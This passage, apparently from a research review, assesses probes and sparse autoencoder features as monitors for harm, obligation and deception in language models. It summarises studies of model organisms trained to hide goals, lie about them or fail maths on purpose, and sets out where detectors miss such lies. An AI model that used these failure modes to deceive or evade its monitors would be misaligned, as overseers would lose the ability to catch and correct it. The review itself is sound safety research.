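Individual words could still mislead the probe. It flagged a prompt about someone who had gone through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, but not when the researchers deleted "emergency". Ethical language could stop it from flagging a prompt, such as one advocating "responsible money laundering". In another prompt, "jammer" scored high for stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes. The researchers wrote these prompts to find weaknesses, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

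GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, which adds further uncertainty. Members of the team agreed with its labels in 87% of the cases they checked, but with each other in only 78%. On a multilingual collection of prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour, they agreed with each other in 58% of cases, little better than chance. The probe still scored 0.90 on that collection, so it may have learned to predict GPT-4o's labels rather than detect what people would agree is high-stakes. The researchers also discarded texts that GPT-4o marked as ambiguous, which makes the test easier than real monitoring.

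A high-stakes probe also cannot replace a probe for dishonesty. McKenzie and colleagues compared GPT-4o's stakes labels with existing measures of deception and found that deception increased with the stakes in some datasets and decreased in one.

### Whether kinds of harm share a direction

Even a perfect probe for one kind of harm may miss another. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trained separate probes for different kinds of harm, but found that steering along the dominant direction of the space they share nearly eliminated harmful output, with little loss of usefulness. These results are compatible if the model's representation of each kind of harm has one part shared with the others and one part of its own.

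Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated the two parts. They wrote 100 closely matched pairs of prompts for each of 11 categories, such as a plan for growing illegal cannabis indoors and the same plan for tomatoes. For each category they computed a difference of means, *v_c*, and from a mixed set of pairs they computed a general harm direction. If *u* is the general direction scaled to length 1, then the part specific to the category is

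*r_c = v_c − (v_c·u)u*

which is at right angles to *u*. They added this remainder to activations while three models considered whether harmless instructions could cause harm. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made the models answer "Certainly" much more often. Those for five categories, including fraud and malware, had little or no effect. The order of the 11 categories was similar in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

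A weak remainder supports using a single direction for monitoring, since it suggests that the general direction already represents most of what makes fraud harmful. A strong remainder is harder to interpret. Park and colleagues take it to mean that the remainder encodes harmfulness beyond the category's subject matter. But adding a direction for pornography to an innocent request may make the request seem pornographic, and the model may classify it as harmful for that reason.

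Their results also confirm that a model's harm judgements and its refusals can change separately. In the Qwen model, the remainder for hate raised the share of harmful judgements by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of harmless requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised harmful judgements by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of harmless requests. The training pairs did not separate harm from refusal, because the researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. The category list also includes personal financial advice and political campaigning, which developers may restrict for reasons other than harm, so a probe trained on such a list may learn to detect what an assistant isn't supposed to discuss rather than harm.

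Maruyama and Pace found a similar mixture of shared and separate parts. The directions for violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the general harm direction throughout training, while the direction for privacy violations stayed far from it. However, some of this arrangement already existed in the untrained model, so it must partly reflect the wording of the prompts. The directions also shifted sharply when the developers began to turn the base model into an assistant.

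A direction for one kind of harm can also change across layers. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) compared social media posts about self-harm with control posts in four models. The cosine similarity between directions was 0.76 to 0.92 at neighbouring layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of a model. This change doesn't prevent a probe from working if it always reads the same layer.

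In Gemma, a classifier could identify the posts well, but the difference of means separated them poorly. The study takes this as a sign that the signal is spread over many directions. That doesn't follow, because Sadeghi and Becker's work on truthfulness shows that a fitted direction can separate examples far better than the difference of means. A single direction might still be enough for Gemma.

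### Obligation

Almost no published evidence shows how language models represent obligation internally. Searches for probing studies of obligation return studies of what models write instead. Ying and colleagues' probes could distinguish accepted from unaccepted conduct, but an act can be acceptable without being a duty. Older software can find obligations in contracts, though one such system does this by predicting a word such as "must" and converting it into a label.

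The closest experiment on model internals concerns ethical theories rather than particular duties. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) recorded the activations of three models under a neutral instruction and under instructions to follow an ethical framework, used the differences as steering directions, and found that the directions for competing frameworks were interchangeable. Because each direction came from a contrast between an ethical instruction and a neutral one, they may all mainly reflect the effect of receiving an ethical instruction. The final tests also used only eight situations. The result is therefore a reason for caution about this way of finding directions, and it provides little evidence about whether models represent duty.

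Behavioural studies show how strongly models associate obligation with a few words. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) took 445 sentences from a collection about duties and 445 from one about everyday situations, and added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". They asked models whether each sentence was deontic, meaning that it expresses an obligation. The table shows the share of sentences that each of four of the models judged deontic.

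| Model | Duties, no modal | Duties, modal | Everyday, no modal | Everyday, modal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 93% | 1% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Gemma 9B | 90% | 100% | 1% | 89% |

People also respond to modals such as "must" and "have to", but less strongly than the models do. On a scale from 0 to 5, adding a modal raised people's average rating of the everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33, and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90. "Must" affected the models' answers most and "have to" least.

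Whether this is a bias depends partly on what the question means. "You must bring an umbrella" expresses an obligation even if nobody is really obliged to bring one, so a model that calls the sentence deontic may just be describing its grammar. The effect persisted when Park, Lee and Choi asked whether the sentence mandates compliance in all cases, but that question can also be read as being about grammar. The low scores GPT-4o gave to sentences that express duties without a modal verb are a clearer problem, although people gave those sentences only a middling 3.11. Showing models worked examples with reasoning reduced the effect.

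Models also use obligation words differently from people in writing. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, counted modals in news stories, answers to questions, fiction, student essays and personal advice. As a group, "must", "should", "have to" and similar expressions were less common in AI-written text than in human text in every comparison. The gap was largest for "should", "have to" and "had to". "Need to" was at least as common in AI text as in human text in instructions and answers, but not in persuasive student essays. The counts include uses unrelated to duty, such as "the train should arrive soon", so they measure writing style rather than the number of obligations in a text.

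Together, these habits could easily make a probe for obligation unreliable. Suppose a developer has GPT-4o label equal numbers of sentences from the four groups in the table. At the table's rates, the labels would match the presence of a modal verb about 97% of the time, so a probe trained on them would learn to detect modal verbs. It would then miss many obligations in AI-written text, where those verbs are less common.

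A better test has to separate the modal verb from the duty. "Maya must be tired after writing the report" contains "must" but no duty, because the speaker is only inferring that she is tired. "Maya promised the client the report by noon" describes a duty without a modal. A probe that detects duty will score the second sentence higher than the first, and one that detects the verb will do the reverse. The test also needs a sentence with both a modal and a duty, and one with neither.

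| Sentence | Modal | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Maya must send the client the report by noon. | Yes | Yes |
| Maya promised the client the report by noon. | No | Yes |
| Maya must be tired after writing the report. | Yes | No |
| Maya is tired after writing the report. | No | No |

Suppose a duty adds *d* to the activation and a modal adds *m*. If the training data contain only sentences like the first and last, the difference of means is *d + m*, and a probe that reads only the verb has an AUROC of 1. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the difference is

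*[(d + m) + d]/2 − [m + 0]/2 = d*

The modal cancels out, and the AUROC of a probe that reads only the verb falls to 0.5.

The word "promised" could become the next shortcut, so the examples also need promises that no longer bind, such as one the client has released Maya from. They also need duties that nobody promised to fulfil, such as a lifeguard's duty to a struggling swimmer.

Even a probe that passed these tests would detect only descriptions of duties. To test a probe for duties that bind the model itself, a researcher could have a coding assistant publish the same change to a program in two conversations, one where the user has asked to approve every change first and one where the user has waived approval. Publishing without approval would break an obligation only in the first conversation.

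## Whether sparse autoencoders find features for value concepts

Probes for honesty, harm and moral values all start from labelled examples, and many of their failures come from badly chosen examples. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from a model's activations without any labels, so if the model has a single concept of dishonesty, a feature for it might appear without anyone having to collect examples of lies. But the features also depend on how researchers train the autoencoder, and the usual training favours some kinds of concept over others.

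### What the training rewards

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a typical training objective for sparse autoencoders. For an activation *x*, a constant *c* and features with strengths *f* and directions *v* of length 1, training minimises the average over all tokens of

*‖x − (c + f₁v₁ + … + f_m v_m)‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f_m)*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by *λ*, penalises feature strengths so that few features are active at once. Neither term depends on what the features mean.

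The sparsity penalty may favour features for concepts that are concentrated at a few tokens over those spread across many. Suppose a concept adds *z* units to the activation along its own direction, at right angles to all the other features. Without a feature for the concept, the squared error is *z²*. If the penalty is *λ* per unit of feature strength, the best strength for a new feature is *z − λ/2*, which lowers the total loss (error plus penalty) by *(z − λ/2)²*, provided that *z* is above *λ/2*. If *λ* is 1, a feature for a concept that adds 3 units at a single token lowers the loss by 6.25. A concept that adds 1 unit at each of nine tokens has the same total squared size, but a feature for it lowers the loss by only 9 × 0.25 = 2.25. A dictionary has a limited number of features, so the concentrated concept is more likely to get one. An alarming word might be concentrated in this way,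 while a deception that develops over a whole paragraph might be spread out.

How often a concept occurs also matters, because a feature reduces the dictionary's training loss each time its concept appears in the text. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-sized model. Among chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they found that common ones were much more likely than rare ones to have their own feature. They estimated that a dictionary needs roughly a billion working features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The model could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

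The training text for these dictionaries contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with users, so the dictionaries probably had few or no examples from which to learn a feature for an assistant's own lies.

### Deception and sycophancy features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Even so, in May 2024 the same team reported features for secrecy, manipulation, sycophantic praise, treacherous turns, and openness and honesty. Steering with some of them changed the model's behaviour to match. When the researchers set the secrecy feature to five times its usual maximum, Claude planned in its private notes to lie to the user. When they raised the sycophancy feature in the same way, it lavished praise on someone who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". In another test, a user asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although it cannot do this. Raising the honesty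 feature made it answer accurately.

These results showed that the method could find abstract features in a commercial model, but Templeton and colleagues cautioned that a model can represent lying without lying, and that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety. Most of the texts that activated the features were about people. One text that strongly activated the treacherous-turn feature was a complaint about a company that added advertisements once it dominated its market. Such a feature detects stories of this kind, and may or may not be active when the model itself deceives someone.

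The researchers also found it hard to measure how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present. For a few simple features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, they confirmed that the concept was present when the feature was strongly active. This is evidence about how often a monitor would raise false alarms, but not about how often it would miss the concept, because a list of a feature's strongest examples leaves out the cases where the feature failed to respond.

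### Features for words and features for passages

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether focusing on single tokens limits what a dictionary contains. They trained several dictionaries on the same layer of a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with 65,536 features and the same billion tokens of text. An ordinary dictionary reconstructed the activation at each token. Mean-Chunk reconstructed the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. Cross-Chunk used one passage's average to predict that of the next passage in the same document, which rewards information the two passages share.

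To compare the dictionaries, the researchers drew 1,000 features at random from each. A language model judged each feature using ten texts that strongly activated it, each from a different document. The model was not told which dictionary the feature came from. It counted a feature as high-level if one meaning or function explained at least six of the texts and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation mark, was enough to explain the pattern. Of the ordinary dictionary's features, 17.2% were high-level, compared with 34.8% for Mean-Chunk, a difference too large for chance to explain in samples of this size.

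The census covered high-level concepts in general, so a feature for medical research could be counted as easily as one for dishonesty. The researchers didn't separate out value concepts. The result supports the idea that training on single tokens favours surface patterns, but it doesn't show that averaging doubles the number of features for values.

A second test looked for backtracking, where a writer or character revises a plan after meeting an obstacle. The word "wait" often accompanies backtracking, but it also appears in unrelated sentences such as "Please wait by the entrance". For each dictionary, Wang and colleagues chose the feature that best picked out backtracking in texts written by a language model. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of unrelated documents, then had the model write new passages that kept the backtracking but avoided cue words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk's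 feature caught 66% of these passages. The features from two token-level dictionaries, one of which also encouraged neighbouring tokens to have similar features, each caught under 5%, about what random flagging could achieve.

The test was harder for the token-level dictionaries because the rewriting removed the words that had activated their features. Wang and colleagues say they did this deliberately, since people searching for examples of reasoning will often meet texts without such words. Each dictionary could also use only one feature, and a combination might have done better. Even so, the features relied on cue words, which would matter just as much in a feature for dishonesty.

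Averaging weakens the signal a monitor gets from a short lie. A four-token lie such as "All tests pass" in a 128-token passage contributes only 1/32 as much to the average as it does at those four tokens. Averaging also reduces random noise, so the lie may still be detectable, but this kind of dictionary is better suited to sustained deception than to one false sentence.

### A deception feature with gaps

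In a larger dictionary, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. Claude's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, while the largest had eleven. Splitting need not harm a monitor if the developer can find all the narrower features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a less visible problem, in which a broad feature remains but stops responding to some of the cases it seems to cover.

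A simplified case shows how this could happen to a feature for deception. Suppose a model represents deception by a direction *p*, and whatever distinguishes scam emails from other deception by a direction *q*. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. An ordinary lie has activation *p*, and a scam email, which is always deceptive, has *p + q*. Two different dictionaries can each reconstruct both activations perfectly.

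| Dictionary | "Deception" feature | "Scam" feature | Strengths for an ordinary lie | Strengths for a scam email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive | *p* | *q* | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Absorbing | *p* | *(p + q)/√2* | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 |

The intuitive dictionary needs a total strength of 2 to represent a scam email, while the absorbing one needs only 1.41. Both reconstruct the email exactly, so the penalty pushes training toward the absorbing dictionary. Its scam feature includes the deception component, and its deception feature is inactive on every scam email. If scams make up 30% of deceptive texts, a monitor that uses the deception feature can catch at most 70% of deceptive texts without flagging everything.

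A developer would have trouble noticing that the deception feature misses some deceptive texts, because every text that does activate it is deceptive. Each additional narrow feature, such as one for perjury or flattery, would create another gap, until the general feature covered only the kinds of deception that had no feature of their own. The information is still in the model, since a linear probe that reads *p* gives both the ordinary lie and the scam email a score of 1.

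Chanin and colleagues observed the same effect in real dictionaries, using the first letter of a word because the right answer is never in doubt. One dictionary for a small Gemma model had a feature that responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short", which activated a feature for that particular word instead. When the researchers removed the "short" feature's component along the "starts with S" direction, the feature no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter, so it had been supplying the first-letter information through that component.

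Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds released by other groups. Changing the size of the dictionary or the number of active features didn't solve the problem. In a small artificial example, training recovered every concept perfectly when the concepts occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only together with another. They warn that features may be unreliable classifiers for deceptive behaviour. They didn't test deception itself, so we don't know how large the gaps in detection would be.

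Absorption depends on how general a concept is rather than how abstract it is. A feature for the concrete concept "vehicle" could fail to respond to bicycles for the same reason that a deception feature could fail to respond to scams. Value concepts are especially prone to absorption because most of them cover many narrower kinds of conduct.

### Why dictionaries disagree

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would capture a complete set of a model's basic, indivisible concepts, as researchers had hoped. The test involved adding features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Some features improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, which shows that it had been missing information. Others made reconstruction worse because they duplicated information it already had.

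The features in larger dictionaries weren't more basic, though. When the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the features of the first, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations because it favours activating fewer features at once. For example, a dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, but each coloured shape then activates two of them. If the dictionary instead has nine features, one for each combination, each coloured shape activates only one. In the same way, a large dictionary might contain features for "politician denying an affair" and "seller hiding a fault" but none for deception in general.

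Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that researchers should try several. Training a larger dictionary can change the number of features found for a concept, so that number is a poor measure of how scattered the concept is in the model. For the same reason, the many features that Yu and colleagues matched to each moral foundation may not mean that the model represents each foundation in a scattered way.

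An autoencoder's design, as well as its size, affects which concepts it finds. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each common design assumes a particular shape for concepts. Two of the designs it studies suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else, because each feature is active on one side of such a boundary. A third, which keeps a fixed number of features active, suits concepts that differ in angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions. In the paper's experiments, these designs missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions, and a new design without these restrictions found some of them.

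In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out exactly which concepts features with flat boundaries can pick out. They treat a concept as a set of examples and ask whether a group of features can all be active together on exactly that set. This is possible only if no other example lies inside the smallest region without dents or holes that contains the set. Suppose the activations of candid replies lay between those of outright lies and those of misleading truths. Any such region that contained both kinds of dishonesty would then also contain the candid replies. Adding more of these features to the group wouldn't help, but a developer could use a separate group for each kind of dishonesty and raise an alarm if all the features in either group were active.

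Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both use flat boundaries, so both would fail on a concept that no flat boundary can separate. If a linear probe detects a concept but the autoencoder has no matching feature, the concept's shape is unlikely to be the reason.

### Comparisons with plain probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on an interpretability team at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoder features with linear probes for detecting harmful intent. They trained both on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 assistant to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply, and some harmless requests contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. The main test used collections of prompts and jailbreaks that were absent from training.

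The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. The best single feature did much worse, and training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Combinations of up to 50 features worked almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but less well on new ones. The team had expected them to do better on new prompts, because a classifier that used only a few meaningful features seemed less likely to pick up confounds.

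The dictionary also lost some relevant information. Linear probes trained on its reconstructions performed about as well on familiar prompts as probes trained on the original activations, but scored 0.048 lower on new prompts. That gap was 0.039 when the dictionary was trained further on chat.

One feature did help the team find a confound. It activated on question marks, and it separated the training data well because only the harmless prompts included questions. The team corrected the data before the final comparison, so the plain probe's excellent score depended partly on the sparse autoencoder.

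Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 classification tasks such as recognising basketball players, front-page headlines and happy tweets. They tested whether a developer choosing among five kinds of ordinary probe would get better results if sparse autoencoder probes were added to the options. The simulated developer chose by scores on separate validation data, because picking the best of many dictionaries after seeing the test results would have overstated how well the method works. The developer would have chosen a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly.

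On average, sparse autoencoders didn't help when training examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than a plain probe on eight tasks where the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts. One of these tasks was to recognise mentions of a living room in test sentences written in a different language from the training sentences. A probe for this task used eight features, including one for scientific equipment, and keeping only the most relevant feature raised its AUROC by 0.024. A living room is a concrete concept, so poor feature choices aren't limited to abstract concepts.

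*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. This fits the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity whether or not the resulting concepts are useful to a developer.

### Replies to the negative results

Samuel Marks argued that the DeepMind results were weak evidence about the quality of the dictionary. He thinks even a perfect dictionary might not make probes with a few features work better on new kinds of text. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and they might not, whichever method is used to find those concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that a slightly lower score would not have worried him, but that a large gap meant the dictionary lacked the right concepts.

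Marks's argument could explain why combinations of features did worse on new prompts. It is less convincing for single features, which couldn't fit even the training examples. In the same discussion, a reader suggested that the model might have its own concept that is close to harmful intent but doesn't exactly match the labels. A feature could represent that concept perfectly and still predict the labels less accurately than a probe fitted to them.

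Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept the negative results but think the tests used dictionaries for the wrong purpose. In those tests, researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect. A reconstruction can't contain more information about that concept than the original activation, so a probe on features is at a disadvantage. Peng and colleagues recommend using dictionaries to discover concepts nobody thought to look for, such as what makes readers click on a headline. The question-mark feature is a small example. On this view, a company that wants to detect dishonesty should train a plain probe and use a dictionary to look for confounds in its data.

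*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found a much smaller gap for deception when it trained the same kinds of probe on Gemma 2 27B's activations and on its sparse autoencoder features. The probes trained on features did about as well or slightly worse on most datasets. The main exception was a set of lies told under pressure involving harm, where some probes improved, perhaps because the features helped separate deception from other safety-related signals. The experiment covered only one layer, so it is weak evidence that using the features has an advantage. But it suggests that the features together can preserve most of the information about deception, even if no single feature represents it.

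### What a missing feature proves

A missing feature is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a concept. Claude could name London boroughs that had no feature, and a linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly from activations even though no single feature was adequate. The backtracking result is especially clear because the successful and unsuccessful dictionaries came from the same layer of the same model and differed only in their training.

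When a dictionary splits a concept across several features, the model may or may not split it too. In the worked case, the model had one direction for deception, but the penalty made the dictionary divide it between two features. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has a single concept, though. Smith and colleagues point out that their probe may have combined many separate concepts that together distinguish harmful requests, in which case a dictionary without a single feature for harmful intent would be accurate.

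Testing a plain probe for ordinary lies on scam emails can help separate these explanations. If only the dictionary divides deception, as in the worked case, the probe will detect the scams. If the probe fails despite well-chosen examples, the model itself probably represents the two kinds of deception separately.

Dictionaries could also provide a fairer comparison between abstract and concrete concepts than researchers have made so far. Templeton and colleagues found that elements, cities, animals and foods needed roughly similar frequencies to get a feature, but all four categories are concrete. Researchers could repeat the count with value words. If these needed a higher frequency, the model might encode them more weakly or spread them over more tokens, which the training objective penalises. Repeating the count with a dictionary trained on passages would help distinguish these explanations.

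## How well monitors for deception and harm perform in tests

A developer can train a probe to detect lies and measure how well it works without knowing exactly how the model stores the concept. Test results vary widely. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reported a median AUROC of 0.75 for its best probe on seven kinds of model that the team had retrained to hide something and deny it. Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.94 for its own probe on the same seven kinds. Both teams count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, so the gap must come mainly from the probes, the training data or how they ran the tests.

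### Lies that read like honest answers

Much of the pessimism about lie probes comes from Liars' Bench, a test collection that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses by four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the Liars' Bench results and retests several detectors on the collection. The original probes were trained on statements that a model made under instructions to be honest or dishonest. At thresholds that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests, these probes performed near chance on most of the datasets.

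In the hardest dataset, a user with a stated harmful purpose asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question. The model says it doesn't know, although it has shown elsewhere that it does. The original probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually ranked the lies as more honest than the honest answers. A similar probe at the model's middle layer usually ranked the lies as less honest, but flagged none of them at the 1% threshold. A language model that judged the transcripts was the best detector on the benchmark overall, but it couldn't detect these lies either, because "I do not know the answer" reads the same whether or not it is true.

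A good score on this dataset can also be misleading. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, while many of the honest responses are not. Flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) used transcripts from the same benchmark to measure how well probes transfer between kinds of lie. The researchers trained small probes on cases where a system prompt told the model to deceive the user about simple facts. With the most data and access to all the layers they studied, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on new lies of that kind and 0.67 on other kinds. When Llama lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the AUROC was 0.49.

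Training probes on more lies of the same kind usually made them slightly worse at detecting other kinds. Performance on other kinds held steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then declined, even as performance on the kind used in training kept rising. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to detect the instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies without being told to. Wrong labels may also explain some of the failures, since Cooney and colleagues report label errors in the benchmark's harm-pressure data.

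### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues first tested detectors on prompted lies. They gave trivia questions to 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using 64 prompts to induce lying. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. If that trend continued, lie detection would get easier as models improved.

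A model that learned a secret goal in training might be harder to catch. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models they deliberately retrain to misbehave. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them were lying rather than repeating a trained reflex.

They therefore trained 13 new models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One was trained to believe that its user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing, then replied that it had no information.

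The table shows median results for the three detectors that don't read this reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest replies that a detector doesn't flag, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
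| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the reply still often ranked trained lies above honest answers, but at its threshold it did barely better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.52. If it flagged 1% of honest replies, as intended, it would have caught only about 5% of the lies. A language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies with revealing reasoning.

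The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues tested models without the extra training, using a prompt that described the gender secret. The probe on the reply still did badly, so it apparently can't detect this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in this test, which suggests that the training itself weakened its signal.

### A larger dataset and larger probes

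Hollinsworth and colleagues built a much larger training set, called FIBS, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families. About three quarters of the transcripts take an existing conversation and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "Yes" or "No". The original answer and the reply may each be honest or dishonest, so "Yes" is a lie in some transcripts and the truth in others, and a probe can't succeed by recognising the word. This removes one confound of the kind von Klinski and colleagues found in earlier lie probes.

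The researchers trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers. The simplest averages six linear probes that each read one token. The largest, called the axial probe, is a small neural network that compares all the tokens of the final exchange across the six layers. For the largest Qwen model they tested, the linear probes have about 25,000 parameters in total and the axial probe has 7.3 million. In most tests, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score for "Yes" with its score for "No", to cancel out anything peculiar to the conversation.

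In two collections of tests that gave AI agents hidden side tasks, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' visible actions.

Their most striking result comes from two model organisms that deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, which is to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, so only its denials are lies. Once the reasoning is removed, the structure of the transcripts doesn't distinguish the lies from the true denials. The axial probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, and it caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%.

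The Bird Labs model was the easiest of the eight that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested. The table compares the axial probe with a method that needs no training, which is to ask the model whether it responded truthfully and measure how likely it is to answer that it didn't. Recall is measured at a 2% false positive rate.

| What the model hides | AUROC, probe | AUROC, model's own answer | Recall, probe | Recall, model's own answer |
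|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Promoting animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flattering certain researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assuming the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assuming the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Failing maths questions on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
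| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

The probe caught a median of 40% of lies, less than half the headline figure, and did no better than the model's own answer. But the two methods had different strengths, so a developer might catch more lies by using both.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the maths model doesn't believe it has a hidden goal when nothing in the conversation relates to that goal. When they added an earlier example of the model failing a maths question, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. That fits Chalmers's point that a monitor can read only active attitudes. But researchers who explain a missed lie by saying that the belief was inactive need independent evidence of what the model believed at the time. Adding the example also raised the AUROC for the other seven models, so it may simply make lies easier to detect.

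### What data, probe size and definition contributed

Hollinsworth and colleagues used the seven model organisms that the two teams share to estimate how much of the improvement from 0.75 to 0.94 came from the probe's design. Linear probes trained on FIBS that read only one layer had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The axial probe's design therefore accounts for about half of the improvement if the comparison is with the best single layer, and all of it if the comparison is with the worst. The rest, at most about 0.11, could come from the training data or other differences, such as the choice of questions. The researchers have not separated these.

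A larger probe isn't always necessary. In the tests behind the table of eight models, the average of six linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.90, almost the same as the axial probe's 0.91. Combining layers may therefore matter more than the probe's size. The axial probe's extra capacity helped much more in a test where a hint pushed models to give an answer they didn't believe. On most of the models, it flagged 53% to 97% of these lies, with false positive rates of 0% to 7%. The averaged linear probes never flagged more than 42% when the models' reasoning was removed. On the two smallest models, though, the axial probe also flagged many honest answers.

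More training data helped too, though Hollinsworth and colleagues measured this only in the agent tests. The probes' AUROCs were still rising at the full training set of about 153,000 transcripts. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set added 0.003 to 0.007 for the averaged linear probes and 0.004 to 0.026 for the axial probe. Variety had little effect, since doubling the number of families from 14 to 28 with 39,000 transcripts changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. Goyal and colleagues' probes, by contrast, got worse at detecting new lies when they had more examples of one kind. Most FIBS families separate the lie from the words that usually accompany it, which may be why adding more families made little difference.

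Hollinsworth and colleagues could build a large dataset because they replaced "deception" with "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model believes to be false. Most of their training examples contradict a well-known fact or something stated earlier in the transcript. They can therefore label a transcript once and use it for every model, without investigating each model's beliefs. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

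Knowing falsehood is a much narrower concept than deception. It doesn't require an intention to mislead, and it excludes statements that are misleading but true. A high score for detecting knowing falsehoods therefore doesn't show that a probe can detect deception. No experiment measures how much the narrower target raised the scores. The narrower target can't explain much of the gap between the two teams' results, because Cooney and colleagues define lying in nearly the same way.

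### Directions learned from role-play

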